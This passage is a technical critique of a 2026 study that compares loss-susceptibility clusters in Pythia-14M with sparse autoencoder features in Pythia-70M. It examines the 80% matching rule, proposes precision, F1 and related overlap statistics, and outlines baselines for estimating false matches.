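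The public releases don't settle the question. EleutherAI's *sae-pythia-70m-32k* has the right number of features, but it was trained on the outputs of the MLP blocks, not on the residual stream. EleutherAI's *sae-pythia-70m-deduped-32k* has a file for each layer, but it is for a version of the model trained on text with the duplicates removed. The software in EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* uses a "TopK" rule, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active features at each position. Lan and colleagues used such a rule for their own SAEs, but the encoder equation in Gordon and colleagues has no such limit. If Gordon and colleagues ran a TopK SAE without the limit, more features would have been active at each position than the SAE's training allowed.

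This ambiguity also makes it risky to look up the features by number. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, hosts another set for the deduplicated Pythia-70M, also with 32,768 features per layer. Feature 834 of layer 3 in that set may be unrelated to the one Gordon and colleagues call L3-834.

### The matching rule

For each cluster, Gordon and colleagues sample up to 30 tokens in context. They cut out the text from 30 tokens before each sampled token to 30 after it, run Pythia-70M on that window alone, and record how active each SAE feature is at every position.

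The short window removes some of the evidence a prediction could depend on. For example, if an HTML tag opened 40 tokens before the target, it isn't in Pythia-70M's input. The tokens after the target don't affect the activations at the target, because the model attends only to the current and earlier tokens. They only help determine what counts as "unusually active".

That standard is a threshold, computed separately for each feature in each window:

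$$\tau = \max(\tau_{90},\ 0.1).$$

Here τ₉₀ is the 90th percentile of the feature's activations across the window. The feature passes if its activation at the target is at least τ. In a 60-token window, the target must therefore be among roughly the six positions where the feature is most active, and the feature's activation there must be at least 0.1.

A rare feature only needs to be active at the target to pass the threshold, while a common one has to be more active there than at most of the other positions where it fires. Suppose a feature is active at only four positions in the window, with activations of 5.0, 3.0, 2.0 and 0.6. The 90th percentile is zero, so the threshold is 0.1 and the feature passes if the target is any of the four. If a feature is instead active at twelve positions, with activations of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 12, the 90th percentile is about 6. That becomes the threshold,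 and the feature passes only if the target is one of the six strongest positions.

The activation frequency is the share of the sampled contexts in which the feature passes:

$$\mathrm{ActFreq}_i(C) = \frac{\text{contexts in which feature } i \text{ passes at the target}}{\text{contexts sampled from cluster } C}.$$

With 30 contexts, a feature needs to pass in 24 of them to count as a match. Gordon and colleagues rank the features by average activation at the target and take the first one near the top that reaches this 80% threshold. They don't look for the feature with the highest pass rate among all 98,304, and they don't specify how far down the ranking they search or how they combine the three layers. The search could therefore miss a feature that fires weakly but reliably, and the listed match isn't necessarily the feature that fits the cluster best.

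The last step checks whether the feature is specific to the cluster. Gordon and colleagues draw 20 other clusters at random, sample up to 30 contexts from each, and calculate the baseline frequency, which is how often the feature passes in these 600 or so contexts. A feature that was active everywhere, at levels unrelated to the clusters, would have a baseline of around 10%, because about a tenth of the positions in any window reach the 90th percentile. Almost all the matched features have baselines below 5%.

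It is unclear whether a match requires a low baseline. The main text includes this requirement in its definition, but the appendix defines a match by the 80% rule alone and computes the baseline afterwards. Neither gives a maximum baseline. The figure of 259 probably counts every feature that reached 80%, however often it fired elsewhere, because a few matched features have baselines above 5%.

### Two matches in detail

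Gordon and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two clusters. C95 consists of opening parentheses after function names, as in "Let p(b)". Its matching feature, L3-834, is active in 28 of 30 contexts (93.3%), compared with a baseline of 4.3%. The label for C95 describes algebra problems, but the published examples also include medical abstracts, and the feature is strongly active on the parentheses there too. Both the cluster and the feature therefore seem broader than the label.

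The baseline of 4.3% corresponds to about 26 of 600 contexts. L3-834 is also the listed match for C349, another cluster of parentheses after function names, so it must pass in at least 80% of the contexts sampled from that cluster. If C349 was among the 20 random clusters, it contributed at least 4 percentage points by itself. The baseline is equally compatible with occasional activity across many unrelated clusters, which would count more against the match. A list of the clusters drawn would show which explanation is correct.

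C250 contains the answers "True" and "False" in computer-generated math problems. Its matching feature, L4-16089, has an activation frequency of 90% and a baseline of 0.2%, or about one context in 600. This is the more informative of the two examples. If the two answers are about equally common in the cluster, a feature for the word "True" alone could reach only about 50%, so L4-16089 must respond to both words, which the cluster also groups together.

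### Which clusters have a match?

The appendix lists every cluster with a short description and its matching feature, if it has one. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, wrote the descriptions, and Gordon and colleagues reviewed them. They don't report match rates for different kinds of cluster, so the count below was made for this reference. Clusters are grouped by whether their description names one token or several, leaving out 17 that are hard to classify.

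| Type of cluster | Clusters | With a match | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | about 347 | about 223 | 64% |
| Several tokens | about 146 | about 29 | 20% |

The exact figures depend on judgement, because a cluster labelled with one token can contain a few others. But the gap is too wide for a few misplaced clusters to explain. Nearly nine in ten of the matches in this count belong to single-token clusters. Fixed phrases, such as "States" after "United" and "on" after "based", do especially well. About 31 of the 36 clusters in the list's category for them have a match.

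The examples that Gordon and colleagues chose themselves point the same way. They present six clusters as evidence that Pythia-14M groups different tokens by their role:

| Cluster | Tokens | Role | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| C11 | to, on, by, in | After passive verbs | None |
| C58 | h, u, y, o, w | Variables after a multiplication sign | None |
| C63 | will, must, should, would | After a subject | None |
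| C143 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | Exponents | L3-3178 |
| C223 | second, third, remainder | After "the" in math problems | None |
| C509 | In, It, With, Since | Start of a sentence | None |

Elsewhere they list 18 clusters as relatively abstract. Only three have a match: C19 ("smaller", "greater" and "bigger"), C424 ("thus", "therefore" and "hence") and C100, whose only token is the double space between multiple-choice options. By contrast, C17, C154 and C389, which they give as examples of low-level clusters, all have matches.

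One reason for the gap is the rule itself. Suppose the five letters in C58 are equally common and the SAE has a separate feature for each. Each feature would fire on only 20% of the cluster, well short of 80%, although together they would cover all of it. The missing match for C58 therefore shows only that the search found no single feature for most of these variables. The SAE may still have features for them. Whether an SAE has one broad feature or several narrow ones depends partly on its dictionary size.

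A second reason is that Gordon and colleagues read the features at the target position, where a feature that merely detects an opening parenthesis can match a cluster of opening parentheses. A cluster of different tokens is harder to match this way.

If the four digits in C143 are equally common, a feature that responded to only three of them would reach 75% and fail to match the cluster. L3-3178 therefore probably responds to all four. It is also the match for C492, which contains the exponent 3. The cluster and the feature both seem to correspond to the role of a digit after the exponent sign, not just to a particular token.

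The two methods also agree to some extent in the opposite case, where one token has two roles. Parentheses after function names match L3-834, and parentheses before multiple-choice options match L3-31725. The asterisk as a multiplication sign (C57) matches L4-23363, while the asterisk as a marker of italics (C504) matches L2-3029. These pairs suggest that the SAEs also distinguish the roles, but they don't prove it, because the list gives only one feature for each cluster. L3-834 could also be active on multiple-choice parentheses but rank below L3-31725 there.

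#### Near-identical clusters with different results

The missing matches are not all abstract clusters. The "d" in legal citations such as "F.2d" is about as simple as a pattern can be, but neither of its two clusters (C210 and C331) has a match. In several other cases, clusters with almost the same description have different results:

| Pattern | Clusters with a match | Clusters without |
|---|---|---|
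| Opening parenthesis after a function name | C95, C349 | C81 |
| Multiplication sign in algebra | C57 | C155, C279 |
| Exponent sign after a variable | C2, C108 | C158 |
| "an" after a preposition or verb | C26 | C232 |
| "with" in "associated with" | C346 | C355 |

Chance could account for some of these. If a feature's true activation frequency over the whole cluster is 85%, a random sample of 30 contexts will put it below 80% about 15% of the time. A feature with a true frequency of 75% will reach 80% in about 35% of such samples. Clusters near the 80% threshold could therefore fall on the other side of it in a new sample.

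The threshold might also explain C81. An algebra problem can contain many parentheses within 60 tokens, and a feature that fires on all of them passes only where it is among the most active. If the windows for C81 contain more parentheses than those for C95, the same feature could fail on one cluster and pass on the other. Alternatively, the clusters may differ in a way that the short descriptions miss. The category labels are rough, with C81 under "Math", C95 under "Formatting" and C349 under "Code". Gordon and colleagues give activation frequencies only for features that matched, so readers can't tell whether L3-834 reached 77% or 10% on C81. The best frequency for every cluster, matched or not, would let them distinguish near misses from real disagreements.

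### The stated limits

Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate, first because the two methods divide tokens differently. They describe their clustering as placing each token in one group, but several SAE features are normally active on any token, each for a different aspect of it. A token that follows two patterns may be clustered by one while the SAE feature represents the other. They write that the comparison "does not establish a one-to-one correspondence".

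This caveat explains some kinds of mismatch better than others. The 80% rule allows any number of other features to be active on the same tokens, so overlapping features don't prevent a match. If the search puts some of a cluster's tokens elsewhere, the remaining ones can still activate the feature. Features would then be active on many tokens outside their matching clusters, and some features would have no cluster, but the procedure measures neither. The caveat does explain unmatched clusters that are mixtures. If half the tokens in a cluster are there for one reason and half for another, a feature for either reason will be active on only about 50% of them.

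Their second caveat is that the clusters and the SAEs come from different models, which may affect the match rate. They justify using different models by citing their finding that the Pythia-14M clusters stay together in larger models, but that finding is about susceptibilities and is not direct evidence about SAE features.

Lan and colleagues offer more direct evidence that Pythia models of different sizes share features. They compared layer 3 of Pythia-70M with layer 5 of Pythia-160M, using groups of features for topics such as time, countries and emotions. On a measure of alignment where 1 is perfect, the paired groups scored between 0.50 and 0.83, while randomly shuffled pairs scored between 0.05 and 0.15. But they kept only about a fifth of all feature pairs in a typical comparison. Their filters removed features that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces, new lines and end-of-text markers,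 because pairs with these features lowered the scores. A large share of the susceptibility clusters consist of such tokens, so the evidence for shared features doesn't cover those clusters. It also doesn't include Pythia-14M.

A match also can't show that the two methods found the same structure inside one model, because they were applied to different models. Both models were trained on the Pile, so a match may reflect only a pattern that is common in that data.

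Gordon and colleagues could remove this problem in two ways. First, they could run the same procedure with their existing SAEs on the 254 clusters they have already found in Pythia-70M itself. The match rate would be hard to compare with 50.8%, though, because the clusters would also be different. Second, they could train SAEs on Pythia-14M and keep the original 510 clusters, so that only the SAEs change. The experience of Lan and colleagues suggests that this would need far more than 100 million tokens of training text. Otherwise, a low match rate could just mean that the SAEs were poor.

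### Replication and review

Gordon and colleagues released the paper on 19 January 2026, and it is on the programme of ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference. In the conference abstract, they repeat the 50% figure and the conclusion that "both methods recover similar structure". No replications or public peer reviews of the comparison are known.

Anyone repeating the comparison would first have to find out which SAEs Gordon and colleagues used, whether they applied a TopK limit, and how many of the top-ranked features they checked for each cluster. A quick way to test a candidate SAE is to run it on the published examples for C95. Feature L3-834 should activate strongly on the outlined parentheses, with a maximum of 6.33 across the examples shown.

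## Which statistic should decide that a cluster and a feature match?

The 80% rule of Gordon and colleagues puts no firm limit on how often a feature may be active outside the cluster, so a very broad feature can match a narrow cluster. A stricter rule would measure agreement by how much the tokens in the cluster overlap with the tokens on which the feature's activation passes some threshold.

### Measuring the overlap

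Suppose a cluster contains 976 tokens, the mean size in Pythia-14M, out of the full sample of 780,000, and a feature fires on 2,000 tokens, 800 of which are in the cluster.

| | Feature fires | Feature does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the cluster | 800 | 176 | 976 |
| Outside the cluster | 1,200 | 777,824 | 779,024 |
| Total | 2,000 | 778,000 | 780,000 |

These counts are enough to calculate all the common measures of overlap.

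| Statistic | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of the cluster's tokens on which the feature fires | 800 / 976 | 0.82 |
| Precision | Share of the feature's tokens that are in the cluster | 800 / 2,000 | 0.40 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low | 2 × 800 / (976 + 2,000) | 0.54 |
| Jaccard index | Shared tokens as a share of the tokens in either set | 800 / 2,176 | 0.37 |
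| Phi coefficient | Correlation between cluster membership and the feature firing | formula below | 0.57 |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | Chance that the feature is more active on a random cluster token than on a random outside token, with ties counting half | (0.820 + 0.998) / 2 | 0.91 |
| Mutual information | Reduction in uncertainty about membership from knowing whether the feature fires | formula below | 0.0083 bits |

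There is no need to report both F1 and the Jaccard index *J*. Because F1 = 2*J*/(1 + *J*), the two always rank pairs in the same order, as *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) points out.

If *a* to *d* are the four counts in the table (800, 176, 1,200 and 777,824), the phi coefficient is

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

When both sets are a tiny fraction of the data, as here, phi is close to the square root of precision times recall.

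The AUC is much less useful for such rare sets. For a feature that either fires or doesn't, the AUC is the average of the recall and the share of tokens outside the cluster on which the feature does not fire. That share is close to 1 for almost any sparse feature. If the feature fired on 20,000 tokens instead of 2,000, with the same 800 in the cluster, precision would drop from 0.40 to 0.04, but the AUC would drop only from 0.91 to 0.90.

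Mutual information compares the probability of each combination of membership *c* and firing *f* with the probability it would have if the two were independent:

$$I = \sum_{c,f} p(c,f)\,\log_2 \frac{p(c,f)}{p(c)\,p(f)}.$$

The result of 0.0083 bits looks tiny because so few tokens belong to the cluster that membership has only 0.0139 bits of uncertainty. The feature removes 60% of that uncertainty, a figure that is easier to interpret. Another drawback of mutual information is that it is also positive when a feature fires less often in the cluster than outside it.

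#### Why significance tests add little

If the feature fired on 2,000 tokens at random, it would share about 976 × 2,000 / 780,000 = 2.5 tokens with the cluster. The actual overlap of 800 is 320 times as large, so any significance test would reject chance as the explanation.

A significance test would also reject chance for a nearly worthless match. Suppose the sets shared only 20 tokens, for a recall of 2% and a precision of 1%. If tokens were independent, the probability of an overlap that large would be below one in 100 billion, which is still significant after correction for all 50 million possible pairs of 510 clusters and 98,304 features. The test can only show that the cluster and the feature are not independent, which is likely for any two patterns that both involve, say, punctuation. A match should instead be judged by the size of the overlap and how it compares with the overlap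 that a simpler explanation, such as shared token identity, would produce.

### Activation frequency is a form of recall

Activation frequency is the share of a cluster's sampled tokens on which a feature fires, so it estimates recall. The feature in the worked example would probably pass the 80% rule. A feature that fired on 100,000 tokens, including the same 800, would probably pass too, although its precision would be 0.8%.

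Gordon and colleagues' baseline frequency provides some protection, because it estimates how often the feature fires outside the cluster. But a low rate can still add up to many tokens: 5% of the 779,024 outside tokens in the example is about 39,000. The following formula converts a recall *r* and a baseline *b* into a rough precision for a cluster of *n* tokens out of *N*:

$$\text{precision} \approx \frac{rn}{rn + b(N-n)}.$$

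L3-834, the feature that matches opening parentheses in C95, has a recall of 93.3% and a baseline of 4.3%. If C95 is of mean size, the feature's precision is only about 3%. The same calculation gives about 40% for L4-16089, which matches the answers "True" and "False" in C250. Both estimates are crude because the baseline weights 20 random clusters equally and excludes unclustered tokens, but they show that two matches with similar activation frequencies can differ more than tenfold in precision.

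The published list also contains direct signs of low precision. L3-1074 is the listed match for five clusters with little in common: the "D" in a programming function's name (C312), "Let" at the start of a math problem (C333), the variable *v* (C379), the LaTeX command "usepackage" (C399) and part of an Enron email address (C417). It must fire on at least 80% of the tokens sampled from each. If the clusters are the same size and don't overlap, its precision for any one of them can't be much above 24%.

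Feature L4-9348 is a similar case. It matches the double space between multiple-choice options (C100), one of the few relatively abstract clusters with a match. But it also matches the word "type" in a formatting code (C293) and a pair of brackets in cross-references (C388), so it is doubtful that the feature represents the separator between options.

Calculating precision from the contexts that Gordon and colleagues sampled would overstate it. They drew 30 from the cluster and about 600 from elsewhere, so cluster tokens made up almost 5% of the sample, compared with 0.1% of all tokens. The feature in the worked example would fire on about 25 of the 30 and one of the 600, giving an apparent precision of 96% when the true figure is 40%. Estimating precision requires either a random sample of all tokens or a correction for the uneven sampling.

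#### Two tests for an overlap statistic

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 statistics that researchers use to judge whether a description fits a neuron or feature. In one test, they randomly removed half of the positive labels from a correct description, making it too narrow. In the other, they added random positive labels until there were twice as many, making it too broad. A good statistic should drop in both cases. Applied to the worked example, the tests give these results:

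| | Original cluster | Half its tokens removed | Doubled with random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Precision | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| AUC | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Phi | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

F1 and phi both drop if the cluster loses half its tokens or gains many unrelated ones. Recall doesn't change in the first case, and precision doesn't change in the second.

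Oikarinen and colleagues found the same pattern in real vision and language models. When they removed labels, recall as defined here fell noticeably for only 46% of units, and AUC for 53%. (They swap the names "precision" and "recall" because they treat the description as a prediction of the unit's activity.) Only F1, the Jaccard index, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve passed both tests.

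Recall did better in a further experiment, in which Oikarinen and colleagues tested how well each statistic picked out the correct description for units with known functions. Recall scored 0.80, F1 0.81 and correlation 0.88, where 1 is perfect. One likely reason recall came so close to F1 is that, for each statistic, they counted every unit as active on the same share of inputs, so a unit could not raise its recall by firing more widely. SAE features, however, differ greatly in how often they fire. The window rule of Gordon and colleagues limits this to roughly 10% of positions, but that is still about 80 times the size of an average cluster.

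Recall can also be low because a feature fires unreliably, even if it represents the same pattern as the cluster. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests how often features fire on new text similar to text that activates them. Of 1,347 features that were very easy to interpret, 82 fired on half of the new text or less.

### Comparing whole groupings

Instead of scoring one cluster and one feature at a time, a researcher could compare the complete set of clusters with the complete set of features. The adjusted Rand index does this with pairs of tokens:

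$$\text{ARI} = \frac{A - E}{M - E}.$$

Here *A* is the number of pairs that both groupings place together, and *E* is the number expected if tokens were assigned at random to groups of the same sizes. *M* is the number of pairs that a grouping places together, averaged over the two groupings. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Adjusted mutual information makes a similar correction to mutual information, which measures how much knowing a token's group in one grouping reduces uncertainty about its group in the other.

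The adjusted Rand index and a normalised form of mutual information work well when every item belongs to exactly one group. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) divided 2,048 SAE features into ten clusters and used both measures to check whether the clusters changed under different settings. Both would also suit comparing two partitions of the susceptibility vectors.

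Statistics that require each token to have only one label are poorly suited to comparing clusters with SAE features, because several features usually fire on each token. Keeping only the most active feature would discard the others, and the most active feature may not be the most relevant.

Another problem is that at least 282,240 tokens belong to no susceptibility cluster. Treating them as one large group would create about 40 billion same-group pairs, while all 510 clusters contain at most about 2.5 billion. The score would then mostly reflect how the SAE handles tokens that the clustering left out. Dropping them instead would hide some of the features' activity. If 700 of the 1,200 outside tokens in the worked example were unclustered, dropping them would raise the precision from 0.40 to 0.62 without any change in the feature.

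#### One-to-one assignment

Another option is to use the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each cluster with a different feature so that the total score is as high as possible. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses it to compare the directions of SAE features and true features in artificial data. This makes sense there because the true features are distinct by construction.

Susceptibility clusters aren't always distinct. Four clusters contain the word "and" in lists or scientific text (C55, C59, C112 and C367), and all four match L2-1172. One-to-one assignment would match only one of them to this feature and give the others worse matches. The reverse problem occurs when several features together match one cluster. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared SAE features with human labels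 for images and found that small groups of features matched the labels better than single features did.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also report a simpler measure, uniqueness, which is the number of different true features that appear as best matches divided by the number of SAE features. The equivalent here would be the number of different SAE features among the 259 matches. This count would reveal repeated matches while still allowing them.

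### When does a feature count as active?

All the statistics except the AUC and correlation need a threshold for counting a feature as firing, and the choice of threshold can change the result. Under the window rule of Gordon and colleagues, only about six positions in each window normally pass.

If a pattern occurs *m* times in each window, with *m* > 6, even a perfect detector has an expected activation frequency of only about 6/*m*, which is below 80% when *m* is eight or more. This penalises features that detect common patterns in algebra and code, where the same symbols recur every few tokens. Many of the clusters come from such text.

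The rule is lenient for rare features. The minimum threshold of 0.1 is less than 2% of the highest activation in the published examples for L3-834.

Using the same threshold in every window would avoid both problems. Klotz and colleagues and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso count any activation above zero. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues set a separate threshold for each feature, at a chosen percentile of its activations over the whole corpus. The second method is better for comparing features whose typical activations differ. A researcher who tunes the threshold to maximise F1 should compute the final score on different documents, because the tuning will partly fit chance patterns in the first set.

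The SAE also affects the balance between precision and recall. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in artificial data that changing the number of features active at once improved one at the expense of the other. Two SAEs that have learned equally good features could therefore have different match rates under the 80% rule because one lets more features fire.

#### Using the strength of activation

A yes-or-no threshold treats a barely active feature like a strongly active one. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, use a graded measure of co-activation instead. (They apply it to pairs of SAE features and build it into an optimal-transport comparison of whole dictionaries.) For a feature with activation *h* and a cluster label *c* that is 1 inside the cluster and 0 outside, it becomes

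$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}[hc]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[h^2]\,\mathbb{E}[c^2]}}.$$

If the feature is equally active wherever it fires, the co-activation in the worked example is 0.57, the same as phi to two decimal places. If its activation is instead 5 on the 800 cluster tokens and 1 on the 1,200 others, the co-activation rises to 0.88. If those activations are swapped, it falls to 0.15. The four counts are identical in all three cases, but the feature responds mainly to the cluster's pattern only when its activation is higher on the cluster tokens.

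Average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) also uses activation strength. It ranks all the tokens by the feature's activation and averages the precision as the cutoff moves down the list. A random ranking scores about 0.001 in the worked example, because that is the cluster's share of the tokens. Average precision uses only the order of the activations, so a few extremely high values can't dominate it as they can the co-activation measure.

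No measure of how closely a feature's firing matches a cluster shows that the two reflect the same computation. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two features can fire in exactly the same pattern while adding unrelated directions to the model's activations. Klotz and colleagues similarly point out that, in images, a feature can correlate with a label because of the background.

### Which position and which layer?

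Susceptibility concerns the prediction of a token, which the model makes at the preceding position, but Gordon and colleagues read the SAE features at the token itself. Their procedure therefore favours features that detect a token over features that help to predict it.

C63 shows how much this could matter. It contains "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, as in "The committee will", and it has no matching feature. Different features might be active at each position:

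| Position | Possible feature | Likely recall on C63 | Likely limit on precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target ("will") | The word "will" | About 25%, if the four verbs are equally common | "Will" also occurs in other clusters, such as C411 |
| Target ("will") | Any modal verb | High | C14 and C400 also contain modal verbs |
| Prediction ("committee") | End of a subject | High | Most subjects precede other verbs |
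| Prediction ("committee") | A modal verb is likely to come next | High | Another word often follows |

The published results fit the first row best, but they don't settle the matter. C411, which contains only "will" in grant proposals, matches L2-12242. C400, which is mostly "can" with some "could", "may" and "would", matches L4-31978. Single-word detectors could explain both matches if "can" makes up at least 80% of C400. C63 mixes several verbs, so no single-word detector could match it. If L4-31978 also fires on "could" and "may", the SAE has a broader feature for modal verbs, and the lack of a match for C63 would need another explanation.

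Reading features at the prediction position might reveal a match for C63 that can't be found at the target position. The closest counterpart would be a feature for "a modal verb is likely to come next", because the susceptibilities concern that prediction. An "end of a subject" feature could easily pass the 80% rule, but it would be weaker evidence because it would probably also match C140, which contains "is" and other auxiliary verbs after subjects. Unlike activation frequency, precision would distinguish the two features.

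Activations at the prediction position depend only on the context, so they are identical whether "The committee" is followed by "will" or "has". Susceptibility differs between the two because it also depends on the token that follows. If modal verbs follow in only 30% of the contexts where a feature fires, its precision for modal verbs can't exceed 30%, even if the feature is ideal for predicting them. Scores at this position are therefore not directly comparable with scores at the target position. A measure of how much the feature raises the logit of the actual next token would depend on both context and token, as susceptibility does.

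The choice of layer raises a related issue. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to one word and its variants. In GPT2-Small, 91% of these features were in the first layer. Across several models, deleting such features in early layers disrupted the layers that followed, while deleting them in late layers changed the output directly.

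Gordon and colleagues used layers 2 to 4 of Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. If Pythia resembles GPT2-Small, this range omits the layer where simple word detectors are most concentrated, which makes the high match rate for single-token clusters more notable. The range also omits the last layer, where features for the next token should be closest to the output. But Pythia may not share GPT2-Small's pattern. Cho and colleagues found single-token features spread over more layers in Gemma-2-2B, and almost none with the SAEs they examined for two 8-billion-parameter models. Reporting results for each layer separately would be safer than counting a match in any of three. Adding layers and positions also gives each cluster more chances to match by accident, so any baseline must have the same number of chances.

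### What to report

F1 is the best single statistic for deciding whether a cluster and a feature match. It is high only when precision and recall are both high, it passes both tests of Oikarinen and colleagues, and it is unaffected by the hundreds of thousands of tokens outside both sets. The search should pick the feature with the highest F1 among all the features, not stop at the first one that passes a threshold.

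F1 should appear with four other results:

- **Precision, recall and the sizes of both sets.** An F1 of 0.54 could mean a broad feature that covers most of a cluster or a narrow one that covers a small part of it.
- **Average precision.** This shows whether the match depends on the activation threshold. A feature with a low F1 but a high average precision probably has a badly chosen threshold.
- **Scores at the target and prediction positions, for each layer.** These help to separate features that recognise a token from features that help to predict it.
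- **The feature's tokens outside the cluster, divided into unclustered tokens and tokens in other named clusters.** For L2-1172, many of these tokens are probably in the other three clusters for "and". The precision for each cluster would then be low because the search split one pattern into pieces, not because the feature is unrelated to it.

Each score also needs a margin of error. Tokens from one document are not independent, so it is better to resample whole documents, as Suvorikova and colleagues do, than individual tokens.

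Any F1 cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. The feature in the worked example would pass a cutoff of 0.5 but not one of 0.6. The distribution of the best F1 scores across all 510 clusters would therefore be more informative than a count of matches. Computing it would require running Pythia-70M on a 60-token window for each of the 780,000 tokens, or about 47 million tokens in total, which is a small job for a model of that size.

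## How many matches would occur without a shared mechanism?

A cluster and a feature can overlap closely without reflecting the same mechanism. Suppose a cluster contains only the word "and", and a feature fires whenever the model reads "and". They will match even if the cluster reflects how the model predicts the word and the feature only detects the word. The 50.8% match rate is therefore hard to interpret without a false-match rate, which is the share of comparison groups that would match a feature because of some simple property, such as containing a single token.

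Gordon and colleagues don't report a match rate for any comparison group. Their baseline frequency instead measures how often a feature that has already matched one cluster fires in 20 others. Finding a false-match rate would require building comparison groups, running the whole search on each and counting the matches.

### How common are token detectors?

About 64% of the clusters built around one token have a match, compared with about 20% of those that join several tokens. Features that simply detect a token could explain this gap, if SAEs contain enough of them.

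Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in a set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens. When they fed the model individual tokens with no other text, 76% of the features in layer 8 responded to at least one token. They attribute this to the training data, where a few short sequences occur millions of times more often than most others. An SAE can greatly lower its average error by memorising these common sequences.

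Cho and colleagues used a stricter definition, in which a single word and its variants must dominate a feature's 20 strongest activations. They found 364 such features among the 294,912 in GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. The count fell to 148 when they tightened the thresholds and rose to 7,171 when they loosened them and admitted fragments of words.

If the same rates held for the 98,304 features that Gordon and colleagues searched, those features would include 50 to 2,400 token detectors by Cho and colleagues' definitions, or 34,000 to 44,000 by Dooms and Wilhelm's estimate. Fifty detectors would be too few to account for the roughly 220 single-token clusters with a match, while 44,000 would easily be enough. None of these definitions corresponds exactly to the 80% rule, so only running the search on groups of identical tokens would reliably show how many matches to expect without a shared mechanism.

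A search for more abstract features can also return token detectors. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, selected the 100 features whose activations differed most between text with step-by-step reasoning and text without it. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated 45% to 90% of the selected features. They ran further tests with counterexamples and found no feature that reliably tracked reasoning.

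They suggest that the sparsity penalty favours such cues. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recurring token adds a vector of length 1 to the activations along one direction, while the varied text around it adds a vector of length 1 spread over 100 orthogonal directions, or about 0.1 in each. A penalty that shrinks every value by 0.2, and sets anything smaller to zero, leaves 0.8 of the token's contribution and almost nothing of the context's. This example leaves out how an SAE is trained, but it fits clusters such as C95, where the opening parenthesis is constant and the surrounding text varies.

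The insertion test would also work for C95. If L3-834 fires on an opening parenthesis inserted at random into ordinary prose, the function name before the parenthesis is not what activates it.

### Comparison groups for the clusters

The table lists six kinds of comparison group, roughly from the weakest test to the strictest. Stricter tests would rule out more of the simple explanations for a match.

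| Comparison groups | What they share with the real clusters | What a higher match rate for the real clusters would show |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets of tokens | Size | The clusters contain patterns that features can detect |
| Groups by token identity | The token | The match depends on context as well as the token |
| Groups by the last two tokens | The token and the one before it | The match depends on wider context |
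| Clusters from Gaussian weight noise | The model, the text and the search procedure | Sampling that follows the loss improves agreement with the SAE |
| Clusters of raw activations | The text and the search procedure | Susceptibilities agree with the SAE better than the activations themselves do |
| Real clusters with membership shuffled among occurrences of the same token | Size and exact mixture of tokens | The feature responds to the contexts that the cluster picks out |

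Random token sets are too weak a baseline. For any feature, a random token reaches the 90th percentile of its window only about 10% of the time. The probability of this happening in at least 24 of 30 contexts is about 3 in 10¹⁹, so even a search over all the features and clusters should produce no matches.

**Token identity** is a much more plausible alternative explanation. For a cluster of "and", the comparison group would be 30 occurrences of "and" from anywhere in the sample. L2-1172 matches four different clusters of this word, so it would very probably match the comparison group too, and those four matches would then be almost no evidence about context. More than a third of the single-token clusters have no match, so the search evidently doesn't find a detector for every token, and the baseline would be below 100%.

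A plain count of each feature's most common tokens can be a strong baseline for grouping SAE features. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues compared it with grouping by graphs of the tokens that occur near strong activations. The count produced purer groups, with a score of 0.854 against 0.760. The comparison somewhat favours the count, because the labels used for scoring also came from the characters in the most common tokens.

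A baseline that groups tokens by the last two tokens would reproduce some clusters completely, such as "States" after "United". About 31 of the 36 fixed-phrase clusters have a match, and none of those matches could beat this baseline. C95 is a better candidate for beating it, because many different function names come before its parentheses. The baseline may need a third token, though, since Dooms and Wilhelm found that the last three tokens were generally enough to approximate GPT-2 Small's internal state, in late layers as well as early ones.

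Many pairs of tokens will occur only once or twice in the sample of 780,000. Groups defined by their text don't need susceptibilities, so extra examples can come from anywhere in the Pile.

Sampling with Gaussian weight noise, which does not use the loss, has already produced 288 clusters, but they have not been compared with the SAE. The raw match rates could mislead because the Gaussian clusters contain a narrower range of tokens, and narrow clusters match more often. If 80% of the Gaussian clusters were single-token clusters, and each type matched at the same rate as in the usual clusters, the overall match rate would be 55%. The Gaussian clusters would then appear to agree better with the SAE only because they were simpler. A fair comparison would compare clusters with similar token entropy.

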